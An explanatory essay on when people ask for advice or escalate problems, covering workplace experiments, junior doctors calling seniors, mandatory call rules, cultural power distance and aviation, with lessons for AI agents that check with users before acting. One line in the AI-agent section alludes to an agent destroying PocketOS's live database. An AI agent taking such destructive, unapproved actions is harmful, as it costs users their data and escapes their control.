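In one of the experiments Brooks and Gino describe in Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*, 199 students were about to answer seven questions from an IQ test. They could first ask for advice from a partner who had supposedly taken the test already, send the partner a neutral greeting, or send nothing. Half the students earned a dollar for every correct answer, and the other half earned a dollar for every point the partner gave them when rating their competence from 1 to 7. Among students paid for correct answers, 73.5% asked for advice, compared with 32.7% of those paid for their ratings.

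Brooks and Gino attribute the gap to a wish to appear competent. That probably explains some of it, but students who earned nothing for correct answers also had little reason to want advice, even if asking did no harm. The result does show that most of these students didn't expect asking for advice to raise their rating, since a higher rating would have earned them money.

Another experiment tested how asking for advice affects the impression a person makes. 170 students did a timed brain teaser, believing that an anonymous partner in the room would do the same one later. A computer played the partner. It sent some students the message "I hope it went well", and sent the others the same words followed by "Do you have any advice?" The students who were asked for advice rated their partner as more competent and were more inclined to ask that partner for advice on a similar task.

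Brooks and Gino attribute this to flattery. In follow-up studies, being asked for advice flattered people and made them more confident, which improved their opinion of the person asking. Roughly, advisers think highly of their own judgment, so they assume that anyone who seeks it is clever too. Flattery can work even when it is insincere. Brooks and Gino cite experiments by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, in which people thought better of a department store after reading a printed advertisement that complimented their sense of fashion.

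The effect of asking depends on the task and the adviser. Brooks and colleagues found that asking made a better impression when the task was hard, when the asker went to the rater rather than someone else, and when the adviser was an expert. On a very easy task, asking neither helped nor hurt. When an experimenter asked people for advice on a subject they had named as a personal weakness, such as sport or geography, they were perplexed and thought less of the experimenter.

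Much of this pattern would make sense without flattery. It is sensible to ask an expert about something hard and odd to ask someone who knows nothing about it, so raters may just be judging whether the question was a good idea. But that wouldn't explain why people are more impressed by someone who asks them than by someone who asks somebody else, whereas flattery does.

The setup also favored the simulated partner. The raters had just done the task, the partner hadn't started, and one short message was almost all the raters had to judge by. A manager who has watched a new employee work for three weeks knows a lot more, so a single question should do less to raise or lower the manager's opinion.

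### Who collected the data?

Readers now have reason to be careful with this paper. *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, by Bazerman, Minson and colleagues, recounts that Harvard put Gino on leave in June 2023 after an 18-month investigation, and requested the retraction of four articles she co-authored, over concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after a finding of research misconduct.

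Six of Gino's co-authors, including Schweitzer, set up the Many Co-Authors project to record where the data in her other papers came from. They asked 143 co-authors on 138 papers whether Gino had been involved in collecting the data for each study. Many Co-Authors lists eight studies for *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice*. Brooks and Schweitzer both replied, and the entry records Gino as involved in collecting the data for one study and gives "don't know" for the other seven.

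The paper's Many Co-Authors entry isn't evidence that anyone altered the data. The project covers only where data came from and whether they are available, and it posts the answers without vetting them. But the entry doesn't rule out altered data either, because it doesn't establish who handled the data for most of the paper. The result should therefore get less weight than eight studies normally would, and it makes sense to look for evidence from research Gino wasn't involved in.

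In an older simulation by Katie Liljenquist and Adam Galinsky, which Scientific American also describes, MBA students playing junior managers received a surprisingly negative performance review. Their "bosses" found those who asked how to improve more likeable and more competent than those who didn't. In a later study by Liljenquist, from 2010, asking for advice as a disguised form of self-promotion made people seem warmer but no more competent.

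### What do managers make of it?

That 2010 result comes from the literature review in Friess (2025), in *Behavioral Insights Into Knowledge Work*, which also reports a much larger experiment. Svenja Friess ran it with Lea Heursen and Marina Chugunova, using professionals rather than students. In the experiment, 1,800 people played employees and answered ten five-option general-knowledge questions, earning ten pence per correct answer. They could then pay eight pence for advice, which meant a computer removed three wrong options from every question and let them revise their answers.

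Another 721 people, all with management experience, played managers. Each saw a short profile of an employee, with details such as age range and education, and estimated how many questions the employee had got right *without* advice. The employee earned 30 pence for each point of that estimate, so they could earn up to three pounds from the manager's estimate, compared with one pound for a perfect quiz. In one condition the profile also showed whether the employee had sought advice, and employees knew this when they decided whether to seek it.

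When the choice was private, 64% sought advice, compared with 54% when the manager could see it. Advice was worth the same in both conditions, so this comparison isolates concern about reputation better than the experiment with the 199 students, and the drop is much smaller. Those who were put off still missed a likely gain, because 84% of those who took advice improved their score.

Seeking advice lowered the managers' estimates by only 0.06 of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of 0.22 to a rise of 0.10. A large penalty or a large gain is therefore unlikely in this setting. Fewer than one in five of the managers who could see the choice mentioned it when they explained their estimates.

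Friess concludes that professionals widely misjudge how asking affects their reputation. Individuals did misjudge it, with guesses ranging from a loss of six points to a gain of six on the manager's ten-point estimate. But on average they expected almost no effect, which was about right, and roughly half expected some benefit. Oddly, these same people asked less when a manager could see. Friess collected the guesses after the decision, and asked about other employees with matching profiles rather than about the person answering. Either could explain why the guesses predicted behaviour so poorly.

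The employees' written reasons are easier to interpret. Among those who didn't seek advice, 16% mentioned the manager's opinion when the choice was visible and 2% when it was private. Many more felt confident in their answers. A separate survey of 500 professionals found a similar mix of motives. In that survey, 84% had at some point solved a problem alone even though asking would have been quicker. Of these, 67% gave self-reliance as a typical reason, 56% wanted to learn and 33% feared judgement. Friess cites work by Lee from 1997 and 2002 that had already shown that people often fail to seek advice. But the survey suggests that fear of looking incompetent is one cause among several, and not the most common.

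In this experiment, a computer gave the advice and a manager who hadn't been asked for help judged the employee, so it isn't a replication of the one with the simulated partner. Nobody had been flattered, and asking produced no gain, as we would expect if the gain comes from flattery. In a real office, a newcomer's question often reaches both the colleague who answers it, who may feel flattered, and a manager who hears about it later and has no particular reason to.

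### When does asking lower someone's standing?

Leaders seem to risk more by asking. INSEAD Knowledge's *When in Doubt, Leaders Should Ask Questions* describes research by Irina Cojuharenco and Natalia Karelaia. Only 29% of the 281 managers they surveyed asked questions as often as they could. The managers thought asking was good for winning trust and getting help, but were much less sure that it made them look competent.

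Cojuharenco and Karelaia then ran four studies in which people read about a boss who asked questions, stated conclusions or admitted not knowing something. Asking questions made bosses look modestly less competent if they were new to the role and had fairly weak qualifications. Saying "I don't know" lowered their perceived competence much more. Bosses with excellent credentials looked no less competent when they asked. Readers also saw bosses who asked as humbler and more trustworthy, and were more willing to help them. These benefits largely offset any loss in perceived competence.

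Rosette, Mueller and Lebel (2015), in *Are male leaders penalized for seeking help?*, found in two studies that male leaders who asked for help seemed less competent than those who didn't, while asking made no difference to the ratings of women. In the first study, business students took turns leading small groups on expeditions. According to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business' *New Research*, 65 students rated each day's leader on competence and on how much the leader asked others for help. In the second, 358 undergraduates read about a company meeting in which a male or female leader did or didn't ask for help. The results of the second study held for both an IT company and a retailer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Leadership Style That Can Make Men Look Inferior*.

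The expeditions alone would be weak evidence, because a leader who has lost the way will ask for more help and also deserve a lower rating. The scenarios avoid this problem because the researchers decided who asked, but reading about a stranger's meeting is very different from working for someone.

The role of sex is less settled than these results suggest. INSEAD Knowledge gives nearly the opposite warning, that women should establish their ability before asking a lot of questions because others may be quicker to doubt them. Friess's managers did not rate men or women detectably lower for asking.

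Advisers can also take offence when they learn that the person asking has consulted someone else as well. *Seeker Beware* (2019), a paper by Brooks, Gino and three others, found that advisers think less of people who do this because they expect their own advice to be ignored. Gino was not involved in collecting data for any of the paper's eight studies, according to Many Co-Authors, which received replies about the paper from all four of her co-authors. The offence comes from a misunderstanding, because the person asking wants to collect several views while the adviser thinks they are helping to settle the matter.

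### Why do the results differ?

One likely reason is that asking for advice is different from asking someone else to solve the problem. In INFORMS's *It's OK for male execs to ask directions and business advice* (2015), David Lebel, who worked on the study of male leaders, explains that people who seek advice want information about a course of action but still make the decision themselves. He suggests that turning a request for help into a request for advice can make asking easier. Friess built the same distinction into the quiz, where advice narrowed the options but the employee still had to choose.

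For the new employee with the customer records, "How do I find out which accounts are closed?" is a request for advice. It shows that the employee lacks one fact, takes the manager a minute to answer, and lets the employee do the job next time. "Could you archive these for me?" is a request for help that hands over the whole job, which gives the manager some reason to wonder whether the employee can do it. This difference may partly explain why advice-seekers did well in the 2015 experiments while men who sought help did badly in Rosette and colleagues' studies. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure, since the askers were anonymous partners in the 2015 experiments and leaders in Rosette's.

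Wording probably matters for a similar reason. "Do you know which accounts we archive?" and "I don't know which accounts we archive" both show that the speaker doesn't know, but the question also credits the other person's knowledge. Cojuharenco and Karelaia think this is why their readers were so much kinder to bosses who asked.

It should also matter whether the asker could easily have found the answer. INSEAD Knowledge warns that lazy questions, which people ask instead of doing their homework, may damage a leader's reputation. This is a reasonable prediction, but the experiments didn't test it, because they used only sincere questions that drew on the other person's expertise. Asking one easy question did no harm in Brooks and Gino's study, but neither the simulated-partner experiment nor Friess's quiz tested what happens when someone keeps asking. Repeated questions are probably riskier,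 especially if they show that the asker has forgotten an earlier answer. Users may well judge an AI agent that keeps asking similarly.

Rank changes what people expect someone to know. A leader who asks may seem to lack something the position requires, whereas Brooks and Gino's anonymous partner had no rank. Newcomers fall somewhere in between. Like the boss with weak credentials, they haven't yet proved themselves, but nobody expects them to know where the archive is. Questions about the workplace should therefore be safer for them than questions about their trade. An accountant who asks which partner signs off late filings shows only that they are new, but asking how to read a balance sheet suggests they may not be able to do the job. Junior doctors who call a senior about a patient often have to ask the riskier kind of question, about medicine itself.

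## What happens when junior doctors hesitate to call a senior?

Hospitals let doctors in training treat patients and rely on them to call someone more senior when they need to. In the United States, a doctor in specialty training is a resident (an intern in the first year), and the attending physician is the senior doctor responsible for the patient. Calling the attending is a form of escalation, passing a problem or decision to someone with more knowledge or authority. A patient can die because a resident decided not to call, whereas an employee who archives the wrong customer records can usually restore them.

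### How trainees decide

*Preserving Professional Credibility* is a study of medical teams in three Canadian teaching hospitals. Researchers observed the teams for 216 hours and interviewed them briefly afterwards. They then held 36 longer interviews, using videotaped scenes to bring out influences that people might not think to mention. They used grounded theory, which means building an explanation from what they saw and heard instead of testing an existing one.

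Trainees deciding whether to call a supervisor considered how important the clinical question was and whether they should be able to handle it themselves. They also considered whether the supervisor would be hard to reach or unpleasant to ask. Their own skill, their wish to be independent, and their knowledge that supervisors were evaluating them also affected the decision.

Ashford and Cummings proposed that employees in general weigh benefits against drawbacks in much the same way. But a trainee who wants to manage alone may hesitate even if nobody would think less of them for calling. Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009), in *'It's a Cultural Expectation...' The Pressure on Medical Trainees to Work Independently*, trace this wish for independence partly to an ideal of the doctor as an autonomous high achiever. They suggest that supervisors involve trainees when asking a colleague for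 help, to show that independent doctors ask too.

Trainees in the Canadian hospitals believed asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility. So they built a case for why a question mattered, made a plan before calling, chose whom to ask and saved questions for a good moment. Making a plan probably helps the patient, since a senior can quickly correct a specific proposal. Saving a question is harmless if the patient is stable, but an inexperienced doctor may not be able to tell whether the patient is.

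More recently, Gilani, Gulbrandsen and colleagues (2026) found similar worries when they interviewed 20 residents at five Norwegian hospitals for *First-year residents’ experiences of uncertainty in rural and urban emergency departments*. The residents were slower to seek help in the evening and at night, and could also hesitate when they didn't know the senior. Some felt ashamed of being unsure, or worried about being a burden. One was told to put a "high" cast on a broken upper arm, with little further explanation. At the next morning meeting the orthopaedic surgeons laughed because the cast was much too low, which can't have made it easier for the resident to ask the next question. The instruction didn't make clear what "high" meant, just as the customer-records task didn't make clear what "old" meant.

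Being evaluated makes some residents wait until they understand a case before discussing it. *How do residents respond to uncertainty with peers and supervisors*, a simulation study, found that residents wanted a complete picture and a final plan before they spoke to a supervisor. Waiting for a complete picture defeats the purpose of calling if the resident needs help because the picture is incomplete. Junior residents in *Exploring Junior Residents’ Barriers in Mobilizing Social Capital and Their Coping* also feared that asking for support could harm their chances of a specialty training post.

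Clear rules about when to call encourage trainees to seek support, according to *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of earlier research. Intolerant supervisors discourage trainees from calling, though perhaps only when it isn't clear whether they need help. Those are the cases in which trainees are most likely to misjudge whether they need it.

### How much harm does hesitation do?

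Much of the evidence on harm comes from malpractice claims. Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2007), in *Medical Errors Involving Trainees*, had physicians review claim files from five US insurers. The reviewers found 889 cases in which an error had injured a patient. Trainees played an important part in 240 of these, and 80 of those patients died. Lack of supervision contributed to 54% of the trainee cases and 7% of the others. Problems with handoffs, in which one clinician passes a patient's care to another, contributed to 19% of the trainee cases and 13% of the others.

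The gap between 54% and 7% is partly inevitable, because fully trained doctors mostly work without a supervisor and reviewers would seldom blame the lack of one. The 54% is also not a count of cases where a resident failed to ask for help. In 82% of the cases with poor supervision, the problem was an attending's failure to supervise. The resident may never have called, but the attending may also have ignored a call, or perhaps should have been there from the start.

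Claims are also a biased sample. Singh and colleagues warn that they overrepresent severe injuries, and that reviewers who know a patient died may be quicker to find fault with the care. If a resident hesitates but the patient recovers, there is usually nothing to sue over, so claims can't show how often hesitation leads to harm.

Later counts suggest that the numbers also depend on definitions. Myers, Gartland and colleagues (2019) studied US claims from 2012 to 2016 in *An examination of medical malpractice claims involving physician trainees*. According to MDLinx's *Residents can be sued, too*, they found 581 trainee cases among 30,973 claims, and inadequate supervision contributed to 24% of the 581, or about 140. *Enhancing Mentorship in Medicine with Malpractice Data*, by CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's teaching hospitals, counts 539 cases with trainee-supervision problems among almost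 31,000 that closed between 2018 and 2022. Supervision is unlikely to have become almost four times worse within a few years, so the two analyses probably classify cases differently.

In *Complications Rate and a Multidimensional Analysis of Their Causes of Tube Thoracostomy*, Takeda, Kasai and colleagues (2024) reviewed the records of 169 chest drain insertions at a Japanese university hospital. A chest drain is a tube that lets out air or fluid from around the lung. Doctors in training did 156 of the insertions. Complications followed 6 of the 22 they did without a senior present (27%) and 13 of the 134 they did with one (10%). Takeda and colleagues found no deaths from these complications. The missing senior may not explain the whole difference, because trainees without a senior were probably also more likely to be working at night or without an assistant. With only 19 complications, it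 is hard to separate these factors.

Takeda and colleagues also asked six physicians why they hadn't called a supervisor outside working hours. Typical reasons were that the supervisor might get angry or ought to rest, or that the doctor was too proud to call. Like the doctors who wanted to let a supervisor rest, an AI agent has to consider the time and attention that a question takes from the person asked. Another typical reason was that the on-call doctor wasn't supposed to call another respiratory physician for support, an obstacle that more confidence wouldn't have removed.

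Short periods of working alone may do little harm. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* looked back at residents' work in three Taiwanese hospitals. Patients were more likely to return within 72 hours if a resident had worked independently for more than two hours. The study found no such increase for periods of 30 to 120 minutes, compared with shorter ones. However, patients with complicated problems may take longer to treat and also be more likely to come back.

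### Rules that oblige a resident to call

*Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009) surveyed surgical residents at four teaching hospitals about 80 critical events, such as cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care. Residents hadn't told the attending about 26 of the events, and they considered contact unnecessary for safe care in 61. But discussing the other 54 events with an attending changed the patient's treatment in 18 cases.

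These figures suggest, but don't quite prove, that residents were poor judges of when they needed help. Residents thought contact was necessary in up to 19 events. If they called about all of those, all 18 changes could have come from these calls. Some probably came from calls that residents thought unnecessary, but to find out how many, researchers would have to compare each judgement with what the attending then did.

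Residents reported that every attending they contacted was receptive. The study concludes that when residents didn't call, it was more because they saw no need than because attendings didn't want to hear from them. This differs from the fear and pride that trainees describe in interviews, perhaps because it is easier to say a call wasn't necessary than to admit being afraid. In MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication*, Caprice Greenberg, a surgeon in the research group, says that some residents did not feel entitled to call and others did not think they needed to.

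The hospitals addressed both by requiring residents to tell the attending about any significant change in a patient's condition, at any hour, and giving them a pocket card. CRICO's *Surgery Algorithm* gives the main message as "if you have to check the card, call the attending." The triggers MDedge lists include unplanned intubation (putting a breathing tube into the airway), a new irregular heartbeat, an unplanned blood transfusion and a medication error that needs treatment. A nurse's request to call the attending and a resident's own concern also count.

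Under such a rule, a resident who feels sure everything is under control still has to call. One who is afraid of looking incompetent can point to the rule, so the call reveals less about their confidence.

In *A Policy-based Intervention for the Reduction of Communication Breakdowns*, Arriaga, Elbardissi and colleagues (2010) found that the share of critical events that residents failed to report to an attending afterwards fell from 33% (the same 26 of 80) to 2% (1 of 47). The share of weekend patients who had gone more than 24 hours without a visit from an attending fell from 61% to 33%. Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But there was no comparison group, and if the second audit also relied on residents' answers, they had good reason to say they had followed the rule. The main results concern communication, so they don't show that fewer patients came to harm.

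The policy also produces calls that don't change the patient's treatment. In the first audit, two thirds of discussions were like this. At that rate, reporting all 26 events that residents kept to themselves would have changed treatment in about nine cases. The number would probably have been lower, since residents presumably left out the events that worried them least. A comment in MDedge describes such calls as mere "FYI" but adds that the attendings wanted them anyway. Knowing that a patient is getting worse can be useful even if treatment doesn't need to change yet.

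Reminding people to call may not be enough. In *Improving After-Hours Echocardiography Communication*, a project on heart scans that clinicians ordered out of hours, organisers sent weekly emails and held awareness sessions, but the share of clinicians who said they always notified the on-call cardiologist rose only from 28% to about 29%. Many said they forgot when busy. Adding posters in the workrooms helped more.

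Triggers also miss problems that aren't on the list. Many hospitals use an early warning score, which combines measurements such as pulse and breathing rate, and tell staff to escalate when the total is high. In *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings*, Ede, Kent and colleagues (2024) observed 151 escalations in two British hospital trusts. Half started with bleeding, infection or chest pain rather than the score. If staff had waited for the score, they might have called later in some of these cases, or not at all.

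*Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* found that senior nurses followed or broke the protocol to get the outcome they wanted for a patient, especially one they knew well. Breaking protocol this way may often be good judgement, but a newcomer can't safely copy it.

### Does it help to have the senior in the room?

Hospitals can also have the attending present from the start, so less depends on whether a trainee decides to call. Finn, Metlay and colleagues tested this in a nine-month randomised trial at a large teaching hospital, reported in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (2018). The trial covered 1,259 patients and 22 attendings, and each attending worked under both arrangements in random order.

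Under closer supervision, the attending joined the morning rounds on patients already in hospital. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors, patient safety* (2019) explains that under standard supervision, the attending directly supervised only new admissions and met the residents later in the day to discuss the other patients.

| Measure | Standard supervision | Attending on the round |
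|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Minutes spent discussing established patients | 202 | 202 |
| Minutes interns spoke | 64 | 55 |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| More senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |

The error rate was 15% lower when the attending joined the round, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (P = 0.21). The trial therefore didn't show that closer supervision prevents errors, though it didn't rule out a useful reduction. It compared having a senior in the room with having one available nearby, so the benefit could be larger where trainees have nobody to call or are afraid to call.

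Interns spoke for nine minutes less when the attending was there. Finn and colleagues timed speech instead of counting questions, so the interns may have asked just as many questions and presented their patients more briefly. But the result fits Ashford and Northcraft's experiment, in which students asked for less feedback in front of an evaluator.

Having a senior present made more difference in the Japanese study, perhaps because of the kind of work. A doctor inserting a chest drain can injure the lung in seconds, while many treatment decisions can wait for an afternoon discussion. MDLinx reports that 74% of the inadequate-supervision cases in Myers and colleagues' study involved procedures, which supports this explanation. However, Singh and colleagues found that supervision broke down just as often in other kinds of work.

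### Mandatory triggers for AI agents

An AI agent doesn't fear angering a surgeon, but like a confident resident, it can misjudge whether it needs help. A mandatory trigger is useful because it depends on what has happened or is about to happen, not on how sure the agent is.

Developers can enforce a trigger more strictly than a hospital can. A busy resident may forget the card, but the harness that runs an agent's commands can block any command that changes more than, say, 100 customer records until the user approves it. A similar block on deletions might have saved PocketOS's live database.

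The agent also needs to tell the user exactly what it is about to do. If it asks "May I archive 4,000 accounts?", a manager who assumes the accounts are closed will probably say yes. "May I archive 4,000 accounts that nobody has used for a year, including 600 that are still paying?" would expose the misunderstanding. A resident who calls with a plan gives the attending a similar chance to correct it.

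Each trigger will also stop some work that was going well. Attendings accepted this, but they are responsible for their patients, and someone who gives an agent a task to save time may tolerate fewer interruptions. Triggers therefore make most sense for actions that are hard to undo or could do serious damage. Developers can check whether a trigger is worthwhile by recording how often users change something when it stops the agent. If users make a change a third of the time, as the attendings did, the trigger is probably worth keeping. If they make one only once in a thousand times, the decision depends on how bad that one mistake would have been.

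No list of reasons to ask will cover every case. If an agent has to ask only when it reaches a limit of 100 accounts, it could archive 50 wrong ones without asking. The Harvard hospitals allowed for such gaps by making a resident's own concern a reason to call. Developers can give an agent the same instruction, but it will only help if the agent can tell when it should be concerned.

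## Does willingness to ask differ between cultures?

Junior doctors in Canada, Norway and Japan gave similar reasons for not calling a senior, so reluctance to ask isn't peculiar to one country, though it could be stronger in some than in others. Researchers often link such differences to power distance, which is how far people in a society accept and expect unequal power. Where bosses have much higher status than their staff, asking them a question may feel presumptuous. Some evidence supports this for individuals, but a country's average power distance is a surprisingly poor guide to how often people there ask.

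### How Hofstede measured power distance

The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede made power distance a standard idea in research on culture, using surveys of IBM's staff. *Hofstede’s Cultural Dimensions*, by Worthy, Lavigne and Romero, puts the total at 117,000 employees in 50 countries between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede worked first with 40 of the company's national or regional subsidiaries and later with 53. Studying one employer made the comparison fairer, because the staff did similar work under similar company rules. But it also meant that each country's score was based on people who worked for an American computer firm.

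The original power distance index combined three questions about how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers, how their own boss made decisions, and what kind of boss they would prefer. On its scale of roughly 0 to 100, China scores 80, South Korea 60, Japan 54, the United States 40 and the United Kingdom 35. *Influence of national culture on mentoring relationship*, an interview study of Japanese physician-scientists, lists these scores and states that juniors are supposed to wait for instructions where power distance is large, while supervisors expect them to take the initiative where it is small.

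The first of the three questions raises a country's score when its employees are afraid to disagree with managers, so a high score can't do much to explain why they keep quiet in front of managers.

A more common criticism is that researchers use the scores, which are averages for countries, to describe how individuals or groups behave. McSweeney (2013) makes this objection in *Fashion founded on a flaw*. One problem is that people within a country vary. *The Mechanisms of Inclusive Leadership on Newcomers’ Proactive Socialization Behaviors*, a study of newcomers in China, predicts that younger Chinese employees will differ a good deal in how much inequality they accept.

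A pattern between countries can also disappear or reverse between individuals, and assuming that it holds for them is known as the ecological fallacy. Even if employees in high-scoring countries asked fewer questions on average, the employees within each country who most respect hierarchy might ask more than their colleagues, perhaps because they are keen to do exactly what the boss wants.

### What culture might change

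*The Impact of Culture on Feedback-Seeking Behavior* (Sully de Luque and Sommer, 2000) gives the most detailed predictions. It notes that nearly all research on feedback seeking had come from the United States, and it groups cultural differences into four "syndromes", or clusters of related values, the last of which includes power distance.

| Syndrome | What differs | Predicted effect on feedback seeking |
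|---|---|---|
| Specific or holistic | Whether people keep work apart from the rest of a relationship, and whether they put their meaning into words or leave it to the setting | People from specific cultures ask directly and think about effort and the risk of misreading. People from holistic cultures worry more about face, so they hint and watch |
| Tolerance for ambiguity | How threatening people find unclear situations | When much is uncertain, less tolerant people seek more feedback and the drawbacks deter them less |
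| Individualism or collectivism | Whether personal or group goals come first | Both groups want feedback, but individualists ask directly while collectivists hint and watch |
| Status identity | How far people accept differences in rank | Where rank matters more, people find asking costlier, hint and watch more, and go to peers. Elsewhere they ask directly, and go to superiors and subordinates |

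Rank could make asking a question harder or riskier. A superior might take the question as criticism, since it suggests they didn't tell the employee enough. Reaching a distant superior also takes more effort. And if feedback comes only from one boss, the employee has fewer other opinions to check it against and may misread it.

The syndromes can also conflict. An employee who hates ambiguity and works in a strict hierarchy will badly want to know whether the work is right but will not want to ask the boss. Sully de Luque and Sommer expect a trade-off but do not try to say which desire would be stronger.

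Two of the predictions look doubtful given the evidence on employees in general. The meta-analysis by Anseel and colleagues found that uncertainty isn't reliably associated with more feedback seeking, so a culture that dislikes uncertainty may not produce many more questions. The accountants Morrison studied chose between supervisors and peers depending on what they wanted to know, so a prediction about whom people ask can only be rough if it ignores the type of information.

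### Do employees in some countries ask more?

Morrison, Chen and Salgado (2004) compared how often newcomers in the United States and Hong Kong sought feedback on their performance. *To seek or not to seek*, a doctoral thesis by Leung (2010), summarises the result as linking more frequent seeking to individualism, which would mean the Americans sought more. But it also links more frequent seeking to *higher* power distance, while describing the Americans as lower in power distance. The second link may well be a slip. The comparison is weak evidence without knowing how large the difference was or how much of it power distance explained.

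The two other comparisons Leung describes are also mixed. Bailey, Chen and Dou found in 1997 that Americans took more initiative than Japanese respondents in seeking feedback on their performance, but that Japanese and Chinese respondents were keener than Americans to hear about their failures. People who ask for feedback less often may still want the more useful kind, which is feedback about their failures.

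Earley and Stubblebine found in 1989 that English production workers were likely to seek more feedback than American ones. Leung describes the English workers as having higher power distance, so the finding contradicts the prediction that people with higher power distance seek less feedback. Leung's description conflicts with Hofstede's scores, which put the United Kingdom slightly below the United States, but as McSweeney points out, workers in a particular factory needn't resemble their country's average.

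The most informative comparison is *The Influence of Personal Values on Feedback-Seeking Behaviors* (Brutus and Cabrera, 2004), which surveyed 711 business students in six countries. The students, most of whom had several years' work experience, rated how embarrassing or burdensome they found asking for feedback, and how much they sought it by asking directly, asking indirectly or monitoring. The table gives the average ratings on a five-point scale.

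| Country | Students | Perceived cost of asking | Direct asking | Indirect asking | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 97 | 2.41 | 2.24 | 2.61 | 3.70 |
| China | 161 | 2.97 | 2.68 | 3.03 | 4.01 |
| Mexico | 125 | 1.87 | 2.82 | 2.62 | 3.59 |
| Netherlands | 154 | 2.07 | 2.32 | 2.60 | 3.58 |
| Spain | 122 | 1.96 | 2.43 | 2.63 | 3.71 |
| United States | 52 | 2.35 | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.73 |

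The Chinese students fit half of the theory. They saw more drawbacks to asking than the Americans did, and they hinted and monitored more. But they didn't ask directly any less; their average was slightly higher than the Americans', though the difference could easily be chance. Canadians and Americans saw about the same drawbacks to asking, yet they differed more in how much they asked than Americans and Chinese did.

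Mexico fits the theory even less well. Hofstede gives it a power distance score of 81, about the same as China's, yet of the six groups, the Mexican students saw the fewest drawbacks to asking and asked the most.

Some of the differences may come from how people fill in questionnaires. The Chinese averages are the highest in three of the four columns, as they would be if Chinese students tended to pick higher numbers. Comparing the gap between monitoring and direct asking within each country reduces this problem. The gap is 1.33 points in China, 1.17 in the United States and 1.46 in Canada, so by this measure Canadians, rather than the Chinese, relied most heavily on monitoring. Students in all six countries seem to prefer quiet tactics, since they reported more monitoring than asking.

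The samples also differed. The Dutch students were on average about ten years younger than the others, and a quarter of them were hourly employees. The American group was small. Business students with work experience are also probably more confident about asking than most newcomers.

### Do beliefs about rank matter more than nationality?

Researchers can measure each person's own beliefs instead of inferring them from the person's country, but they have seldom done so. Cubrich, Elicker and colleagues note in *Contextual feedback seeking* that few of the many studies of feedback seeking test the role of cultural values.

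Brutus and Cabrera measured values as well as nationality. After they allowed for country, students who valued tradition, which includes humility and respect for custom, saw slightly more drawbacks to asking (a correlation of 0.11). Yet these students also asked directly slightly more than others who saw the same drawbacks (0.13). Brutus and Cabrera had predicted this because they thought people who want to meet others' expectations benefit more from hearing what others think. So the same value can make people more embarrassed to ask and also give them more reason to. But these correlations explain only one or two per cent of the differences between people.

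Wanting status can also encourage people to ask. *Self-Construals, Motivation, and Feedback-Seeking* (2008) followed 154 students in Singapore and found that status motivation accounted for a link between individualism and feedback seeking. Zhao's newcomers similarly went to colleagues when they wanted to stand out as competent.

Leung tested cultural values on 486 pairs of employees and supervisors at a logistics company's offices in China and Hong Kong. Employees who put more weight on status valued feedback less as a way to improve their work and more as a way to make a good impression. Employees who sought feedback to make a good impression tended to look for praise and avoid hearing about mistakes. Hierarchy may therefore change what employees ask rather than stop them from asking. An employee who has just archived some customer records might ask "Was that what you wanted?" in the hope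 of a yes, and never ask which accounts were wrong.

*Power Distance Belief and Workplace Communication* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers the clearest support for the idea that rank keeps people from speaking up. The researchers asked 246 people in China how well they communicated at work and how strongly they accepted inequality, for example by agreeing that managers should not delegate important tasks. Those who accepted inequality more reported worse communication with superiors (a correlation of −0.32). The correlations for colleagues (−0.12) and subordinates (−0.11) were weaker and could be due to chance. If the cause were shyness or difficulty explaining themselves, they should have had similar trouble with everyone.

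A second survey followed 211 people over three months. People who believed more strongly in power distance were more afraid of authority (0.56), and people who were more afraid communicated less well with superiors (−0.34). Fear of authority statistically accounted for the link between belief in power distance and communication. In an experiment, Dai and colleagues had 185 people unscramble sentences about either hierarchy or equality before choosing what to do in a workplace scenario. Fear again explained the effect.

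However, one item measuring communication with superiors was "I feel anxiety when I communicate with my leaders". Someone who fears authority will agree with that almost by definition, which inflates the connection in the surveys. The items also cover understanding and being understood, not how often someone asks a question. Still, all three samples were Chinese, so a national average can't explain the differences within them.

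### Hinting in the cockpit

In some well-known aviation accidents, a junior crew member saw a danger but mentioned it too mildly. In 1978 the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while working on a landing-gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel. Ten people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain had not responded properly to the crew's remarks about fuel, and that the other two crew members had either not grasped how serious the situation was or not got their concern across. The board called for assertiveness training for junior crew, and airlines later developed crew resource management, which trains crews to speak up and captains to listen.

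The crew was American, and the United States has a fairly low power distance score, so a cockpit's own hierarchy can evidently be enough to make people speak too softly. Culture may still make the problem worse elsewhere, but we can't tell how much from accident reports because, like malpractice claims, they leave out the cases that ended well.

### What is left for AI agents?

An agent has no rank to protect and no fear of authority, so most of the mechanism that Dai and colleagues describe doesn't apply to it. The user's culture may still matter, but the studies above concern people asking people, and users may not think of an agent as a subordinate at all, so what follows is inference.

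Power distance supports two opposite predictions about how users will react to an agent's questions. A manager who expects juniors to wait for instructions might welcome an agent that checks before acting, while one who expects initiative might wonder why it hasn't just done the job. But a manager who cares about rank might also take a question as a complaint about the instruction. A power distance score of 80 or 40 doesn't show which reaction will be stronger.

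Culture could also affect the answers. Suppose an agent asks, "Shall I archive every account with no login for a year?" and the user replies, "The customers who pay in January may be surprised." In a culture where people rely on context to convey much of their meaning, that may be a clear no. An agent that looks only for the word "no" could take it as a passing comment and carry on. A safer reply would be "Then I'll leave out anyone who has paid in the past year", which gives the user a chance to correct the agent.

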